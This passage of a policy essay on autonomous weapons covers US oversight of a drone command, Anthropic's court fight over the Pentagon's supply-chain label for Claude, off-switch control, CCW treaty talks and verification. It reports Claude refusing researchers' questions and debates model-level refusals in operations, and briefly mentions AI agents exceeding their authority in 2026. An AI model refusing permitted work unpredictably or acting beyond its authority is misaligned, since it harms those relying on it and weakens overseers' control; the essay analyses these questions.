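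Any testing powers given to the new command deserve more scrutiny than its budget. A command meant to field drones quickly has a reason to accept weak test results, and the Pentagon's independent test office already oversees fewer programmes than before. If the new command ran its own tests, someone outside it would need to check them.

It is also unclear who would order the drones into action. The command's stated mission is mostly to build and supply them, but it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". If regional commanders kept control of operations, the new headquarters would act mostly as a supplier. One officer could command much of the American drone fleet if the headquarters controlled the drones itself, which people worried about AI-assisted coups want to avoid. In either case, the directive would require the commander to get senior approval before using an autonomous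 weapon outside the exemptions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also been arguing with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, about who decides what the company's AI may do. Anthropic had let the department use its Claude models since March 2025, and in September 2025 the department asked it to allow all lawful uses. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic later said it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

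Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

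Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. In the case over that law, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and also found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile, and said the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

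Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

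Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but other federal agencies may still use it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

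### Who should hold the off-switch

NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's side of this argument general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

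The memorandum's wording leaves some doubt about whether a supplier may build in restrictions that it declares openly. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" may apply to the whole list, in which case a company could still build in a limit that the government had accepted. If the phrase applies only to modifying a system, even an agreed limit might be forbidden if it could stop the military from using the system.

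The government's best argument is that troops could die if a company switched off their software during an attack, since a base that relied on AI to track incoming drones would be nearly defenceless without it. The department is also accountable to elected leaders and the courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. An enemy who broke into the company might also be able to switch off the software.

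However, suppliers often know best where their systems fail. Amodei's objection was partly about reliability, and an army that ignored such a warning might endanger its own soldiers. The promise to keep to "lawful" uses also restrains the government less than it seems to, because American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. A company's refusal might even help check a leader who meant to misuse the weapons.

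Anthropic adds that the department can buy from someone else. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can decline them without declaring the supplier a security risk. The government can reply that Claude was already part of its systems, so changing suppliers would take months. Anthropic also argues in its petition that the appeals court turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively applies to every contractor.

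The argument against a switch that the company can operate remotely is very strong, because neither the crew nor their commander can know when it will be used. A contract term that both sides accepted before deployment is much less dangerous because commanders can plan around it, but it also does less to prevent misuse. If the government broke the term, the company could sue, but it could not stop the system without remote access.

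A model trained to refuse certain tasks is harder to judge. The appeals court treated this training as a risk even if Anthropic had no access to Claude after deployment. Without access, the company cannot change the model's behaviour during a battle, but the model's refusals may still be hard to predict. For a crew under attack, an unexpected refusal is no better than a malfunction. The company and the military could reduce this problem by testing the model on realistic tasks and agreeing in advance on what it will refuse.

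Removing the company's ability to shut off a weapon does not automatically give that ability to the troops. The directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, but those procedures are useless if the software does not respond or the link is down. A switch in the firing circuit that the crew could operate, and that neither the software nor its supplier could control, would meet the government's main objection. It would not address Anthropic's concern about misuse, because the crew work for the commander.

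### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Britain has debated whether a person must select each target or only set limits on what a weapon may select. In a 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence asked for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. It said this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The policy is close to the American standard and lets a commander send out a weapon that selects its own targets within those limits.

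In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, which urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life. The government declined to adopt a definition, which gives it room to adapt as technology changes but makes it hard for Parliament to tell whether a particular weapon breaks the policy.

A strict rule that a person must select every target would be a serious problem for Britain, because it would rule out the automatic mode of the Phalanx guns on its warships. Britain could accept the rule much more easily for attacks on ground targets. The RAF's Brimstone missile, for example, was originally designed to search an area for armoured vehicles by radar. For Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to identify the target, the RAF added laser guidance so that crews could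 select it. Britain could therefore require human selection for attacks but exempt defence against missiles, much as the American directive exempts such defence from senior review.

China's stated policy is less strict than it sounds, because it covers few, if any, weapons. In 2022 China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, exclude people from the whole process, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and evolve on their own beyond human expectations. A weapon must have all five features to fit this description. Harpy, for example, would not, because it attacks only particular radar signals and does not learn.

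Russia also accepts that people should keep control over weapons, but wants each country to decide what form that control takes. Russia's use of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would not clearly break this policy, even if the Ukrainian account is right. Russian officials could say they controlled the drone by choosing the petrol station as the target before launch.

Israel has not published a counterpart to the American directive. Its representatives say that human judgement must remain part of the use of force and that existing law is sufficient. The Israeli army's reply to the reports about Lavender suggests that it has a fairly strict internal rule requiring analysts to check each person independently, though the officers in those reports disputed how well the army followed it.

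The United States has publicly explained which officials must approve an autonomous weapon in more detail than any of these three governments, but it keeps the results of its reviews secret. Because the explanation is public, outsiders can find gaps such as the exemption for defensive guns. Other countries may well have the same gap without outsiders being able to see it.

### Weapons on bases abroad

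A weapon on a foreign base also depends on the host government's consent. Agreements on foreign troops usually settle matters such as who may prosecute a soldier, and the host can attach further conditions to using its territory. It can also refuse a particular operation, as happened in two disputes over policy rather than weapons accidents. In 1986 France and Spain did not let American bombers fly through their airspace on the way to Libya, and in 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil.

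An accident could have the same result. Gallego warned that an incident with an autonomous weapon might lead a host to restrict or end American access, basing or overflight rights, and that an adversary might deliberately cause one for this reason. Attackers generally gain more by disabling weapons than by turning them on people, but an attacker who used a false target to make an American gun fire on a host country's airliner might achieve more than by jamming every gun on the base.

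The host's cooperation also matters for safety, because the host usually controls civilian air traffic around the base. The crew of an air-defence gun needs to know which airliners to expect and where they will fly. If the host does not share this information quickly, the crew must rely more on radar and IFF (identification friend or foe).

In a coalition, an allied officer may command the air defences of several countries. Governments often lend their forces to such a commander but limit how those forces can be used. Officers call these limits "caveats". The commander can order every battery to "weapons tight", but cannot change another country's approval rules or stop its crews from firing in self-defence.

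The American rules do not bind an ally's crews either. The directive applies to the US Department of Defense, and American sales of autonomous weapons go through the usual export checks, with no stated requirement that the buyer adopt the same standard. When Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, Kuwaiti rules governed their weapons. Even under a stricter US directive, the American crews' safety would still have depended on the two countries sharing IFF codes, flight routes and warnings.

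## Negotiations on international rules

A national directive binds only one country's forces, so an army that worries about the autonomous weapons of its allies or enemies needs an international agreement. States have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By November 2026 they had agreed on a description of these weapons and on a plan to write an international instrument by 2028, but not on whether the instrument would be legally binding.

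### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Its rules are in separate protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join. The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that the other 127 support.

Consensus can produce precise rules. The protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. The rule is meant to protect civilians, but it also protects soldiers of the army that scattered the mines, who may later have to cross the same ground.

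The members have moved more slowly on autonomous weapons. They held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

One of the principles is directly relevant to weapons being turned against their owners. Under it, states developing or acquiring new weapons should consider physical security, "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)" and "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups". This covers much of what an adversary could do, but not a disloyal officer with valid codes. The principle is also not binding, and a state could follow it by considering the risks without acting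 on them.

At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those that opposed this, and the conference agreed only to more talks. In 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), before anyone had decided whether the instrument would be binding.

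### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026, but delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested stopping the clock.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch said that what a system was designed for does not matter. A Phalanx gun would therefore probably count even while its crew kept it in manual mode. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a general class of targets from which the weapon chooses. Apparently, a munition sent against one column of tanks falls outside the description, as it does under the American directive, while one sent to find any tank falls inside it.

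The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from the previous December, describes the measures in more detail. The table matches them to the four ways a weapon can harm its own side. It uses the draft's wording, parts of which delegates changed before September.

| Route | Measures in the December 2025 draft | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Realistic testing, trained operators, understandable displays, and limits on targets, area, duration and number of attacks | Nothing on identifying friendly forces |
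| Action by an adversary | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Nothing on hacking, spoofing or theft |
| Misuse by insiders or commanders | A responsible chain of command, and investigation of possible violations of the laws of war | No check on the person at the top of the chain |
| Software that departs from its commander's intent | A bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without a person | Does not help if the goal was wrong from the start |

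The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final report still requires human judgement and control. Italy's delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that people may exercise this "directly or indirectly", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control. A commander who sets limits and then launches a drone could therefore meet the requirement.

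The deactivation measure is also flexible. The draft called for weapons that people can deactivate "in a timely manner", that can destroy or disable themselves, or both. A drone with no radio link could meet this with only a timer that disables it, which would not protect friendly troops it attacked before the timer ran out. The draft set no figures for how quickly or reliably the mechanism must work, although states agreed on such figures in the mines protocol.

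Security is the most serious omission for a force worried that its own weapons could be turned against it. The 2019 principle on security still stands, and India's delegate said the new elements build on it and the other ten principles. But the draft did not turn the principle into a measure, and neither In den Bosch's summary of the final report nor the campaigners' account of it mentions such a measure.

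That account is in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the text. They had references to design and development removed, as well as references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A crew would want these four qualities in a gun that stands beside them, and engineers have to build in most of them before the gun reaches a base.

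The final text also refers only to the laws of war, while earlier versions referred to international law in general. The laws of war apply in armed conflict, so the elements would barely cover an officer who sent drones against a parliament in peacetime, although that officer would break national law and human rights law.

### The vote in New York and the compromise in Geneva

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

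Support has hardly changed since the committee's first resolution on the subject, which passed by 164 to 5 in 2023, according to a United Nations record. But that resolution mainly asked for governments' views, while the 2025 version asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists the 2025 version as adopted by 164 to 6. Most governments have therefore accepted steadily stronger wording. Some have moved in opposite directions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the latest one, while India voted against in 2023 and was not among the five opponents in 2026.

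Resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government risks little by voting for one. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states that had openly backed treaty negotiations by early September. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its members but far from consensus.

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form.

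Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had hoped for a binding treaty by the end of the year. She told reporters that such a treaty remained possible, according to Anews. She is right that the new mandate goes further than the old one, since the experts must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. But any one of the states that rejected the word "negotiate" can also block a binding instrument in 2028.

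### The case against a binding treaty

The opponents all argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon a force uses. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons might reduce the harm war does. But general rules leave the difficult questions open. A commander cannot tell from a ban on indiscriminate attacks whether a drone may search a valley for ten minutes or three hours, and Austria warned that each country would answer such questions differently.

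Russia's wish to let each state choose its own form of human control has some merit, because a ship's gun and an infantry drone need different controls. But if every state judges its own methods, any method a state chooses will comply with the rule. Russia's conduct in the talks has not helped its case. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that Russia dragged out the November conference to prevent tighter limits.

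The American position is more detailed. In October the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Its delegate had argued in September that states still disagree about how existing law applies and about when a modified weapon needs a new review, and that the experts must keep up with fast-changing technology. Rules written too early could forbid a useful defence or miss a new danger. This is a reasonable worry, though the CCW's members can amend a binding text, as they did with the mines protocol. A five-year process would also end after armies had built their forces around these weapons, when restrictions would require them to give up much more.

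Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against the resolution in 2026. It too holds that existing law is enough. Its strongest argument is probably its need for missile defence. Rockets from Gaza can reach the nearest Israeli towns in about 15 seconds, which leaves almost no time for a person to approve each interception. A treaty that required such approval would endanger civilians and soldiers. But the main proposals do not require it, and the ICRC's, for instance, would allow supervised weapons that fire at missiles.

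China says it supports a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri told Excélsior that she considers this a calculated ambiguity. The most defensible version of China's argument is that states should agree on what they are banning before they ban it. That argument weakened in September, when the experts, including China's, agreed on a description. China has not said what other conditions it is waiting for.

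India wants the expert group to have plenty of time to continue its discussions. Its ambassador said that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology. India has fought wars with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and it would be at a disadvantage if it gave up weapons that they kept. But starting negotiations would not commit India to anything, because it could block a text it disliked or decline to join the protocol afterwards.

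The same reply applies to every opponent, but it isn't quite complete, because a treaty can put pressure on states that stay out of it. After Norway and Britain joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, the United States removed its stocks of them from both countries in 2010. If a country that hosts American bases joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, it might likewise object to some of the weapons on those bases.

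### The case for one

The states seeking a treaty argue that more discussion will not settle the remaining issues. Austria's delegate said so in September, and Panama's proposed that the experts meet for no more than five days a year if their mandate was renewed unchanged. Switzerland suggested bringing in reluctant governments by combining some binding rules with some political commitments.

A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not cover many of the weapons it was written for, which is the obvious weakness in their case. Treaties can change the behaviour of states outside them, but only to a limited extent. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines made these weapons disreputable in much of the world, yet Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear Russia. Armies at the front in Ukraine value drones that resist jamming at least as much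 as those states value mines. Even so, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua.

The ICRC wants bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and limits on the rest. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the last expert session, proposed adding the ban on targeting people to the group's elements. Its best argument is that sensors can detect a person much more easily than they can tell whether that person is surrendering. The line is also fairly clear, since a weapon's target profile either describes people or it doesn't. An army short of soldiers might raise the serious objection that it needs such weapons to hold a long front, and that human gunners also misjudge people. But the ban would also protect that army's own troops, because a drone that attacks anyone on foot endangers their patrols too.

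Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, cited AI agents that had exceeded their authority as another reason for urgency. The 2026 incidents involved computer networks and no weapons, so they are a stronger argument for a rule against unpredictable systems than for a general ban.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has campaigned for binding rules since 2013. It says autonomous weapons are cheap and so can multiply quickly. According to Anews, the UN human rights office says armed groups and criminals could get hold of them. Their low cost makes early rules more valuable but also harder to enforce, since a small workshop can build a drone from commercial parts. A treaty would probably restrain armies and large manufacturers more than it would armed groups.

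The campaigners also blame the CCW's procedures. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus, and the campaign has named the General Assembly as an alternative forum. That route worked for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, when the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere or splitting them up. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to bind the armies that already use these weapons, but much weaker if the aim is to set a standard that other states can adopt now.

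### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Even states that accepted a treaty would want to know whether their rivals were obeying it. Arms control inspectors have usually counted or measured physical objects, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable test.

An autonomous mode is also easy to add or remove. Suppose that inspectors examine 30 drones, chosen at random from a fleet in which one drone in ten has a forbidden mode, and that they always recognise the mode when they see it. The chance that they find at least one is

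1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If the army installs the mode after the inspectors have left, the chance is zero, however many drones they examine.

Inspectors cannot tell from a drone's parts whether it can search for targets by itself. A drone needs a camera and a small computer to recognise trucks by itself, and it needs the same parts to follow a truck that its pilot has chosen. A treaty that banned independent searches but allowed "last mile" guidance would therefore allow all the hardware for both.

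Inspecting the software would help more, but few armies would permit it. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that nobody would have to share source code or training data. One reason is commercial secrecy. Another is that an inspection meant to keep a weapon under its owner's control could reveal to an enemy how to mislead it.

An army's own auditors could use digital fingerprints to detect altered software, and foreign inspectors could also use them to check a drone's software without reading it. However, the inspectors would have to trust the part of the drone that reports the fingerprint. They would also need to keep checking during a war, when the army is most tempted to change the software and least likely to let them in.

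Investigators can sometimes learn more after an attack, from wreckage or from records of the weapon's orders. The Russian drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia show how this might work, and also how much room for dispute it leaves. Such evidence makes it easier to check a rule about how a weapon is used than a rule about what it can do. This is a problem for a group that has just defined these weapons by their capabilities.

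An agreement can be useful even if verification is weak. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies seem largely to have obeyed it. They lose little by doing so, because they have other ways to disable an enemy soldier. Autonomy is much more useful, so the temptation to cheat is greater. Without inspections, states are most likely to keep to rules they would want to follow anyway.

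### What rivals might agree on

A state has an obvious interest in keeping its own weapons under command. Whether it also wants its rival's weapons to stay under command depends on whom they would hit. Let *c* be the chance that a weapon acting without authority attacks the rival or drags it into a war, and *L* the rival's loss if that happens. Otherwise the weapon harms its owner, and the rival gains *g*. The rival is better off if the weapon stays under command when

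*c* × *L* > (1 − *c*) × *g*.

Suppose that *c* is 5%. In peacetime an accidental attack could start a war, so *L* might be 100 times *g*. The left side is then 5*g* and the right side 0.95*g*, so both states want the weapon under control. Once they are fighting, one more attack makes less difference, so *L* might fall to 10 times *g*. The left side is then only 0.5*g*, and the rival would rather the weapon went wrong. On these figures, which are invented, the common interest seems real in peacetime and in a crisis but weak in war. Theft by terrorists is an exception, since both warring states may be targets.

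In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of an incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Neither promise needed inspectors, because each side already wanted to keep control of its own weapons.

Rival states could promise to warn each other when they lose control of an autonomous weapon. A state that lost control of a drone near a border would tell its neighbour where the drone was heading and that nobody had ordered an attack. The neighbour might suspect a lie, since a government could disguise a deliberate strike as a malfunction. Its suspicion would ease if the warning came before the strike and included enough information to shoot the drone down, because giving such a warning would undermine a deliberate attack.

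States could also agree to keep rival autonomous weapons apart. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Navies could add a rule that crews take their guns out of automatic mode when a rival's ships or aircraft pass close by in peacetime. The other side could not see which mode the guns were in, but each crew would have its own reason to comply. On land, states could keep target-seeking drones a certain distance from a border, and satellites or patrols could detect at least the larger launchers.

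States could also share methods of locking weapons and checking orders, because a good lock remains secure even when an enemy knows its design, as long as the enemy lacks the code. Exporters could refuse to sell long-range autonomous weapons without such locks, which would put the 2019 principle on terrorists into practice. States are much less likely to promise not to hack each other's weapons, because being able to do so is too useful in war.

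Existing diplomacy offers modest support for these ideas. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, according to a United Nations account of the vote, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over AI in nuclear command systems. The two decisions show that governments can reject a general text on a subject even when two rivals have already agreed on a statement about it. They do not prove that the United States prefers private understandings to public ones, because the American government changed in between.

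Exchanging information may be the easiest place to begin. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2020 Horowitz and colleagues proposed confidence-building measures of this kind for the leading AI countries. Such measures reduce risk through openness without limiting anyone's weapons. In September the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and India asked for a forum for comparing national practice. These exchanges could cover how each force prevents hacking and what its drones do after losing contact. Governments would leave out anything that might help an enemy, but sharing a general rule, such as that drones never search for new targets after losing contact, would reveal little and could stop a neighbour from misinterpreting a stray drone.
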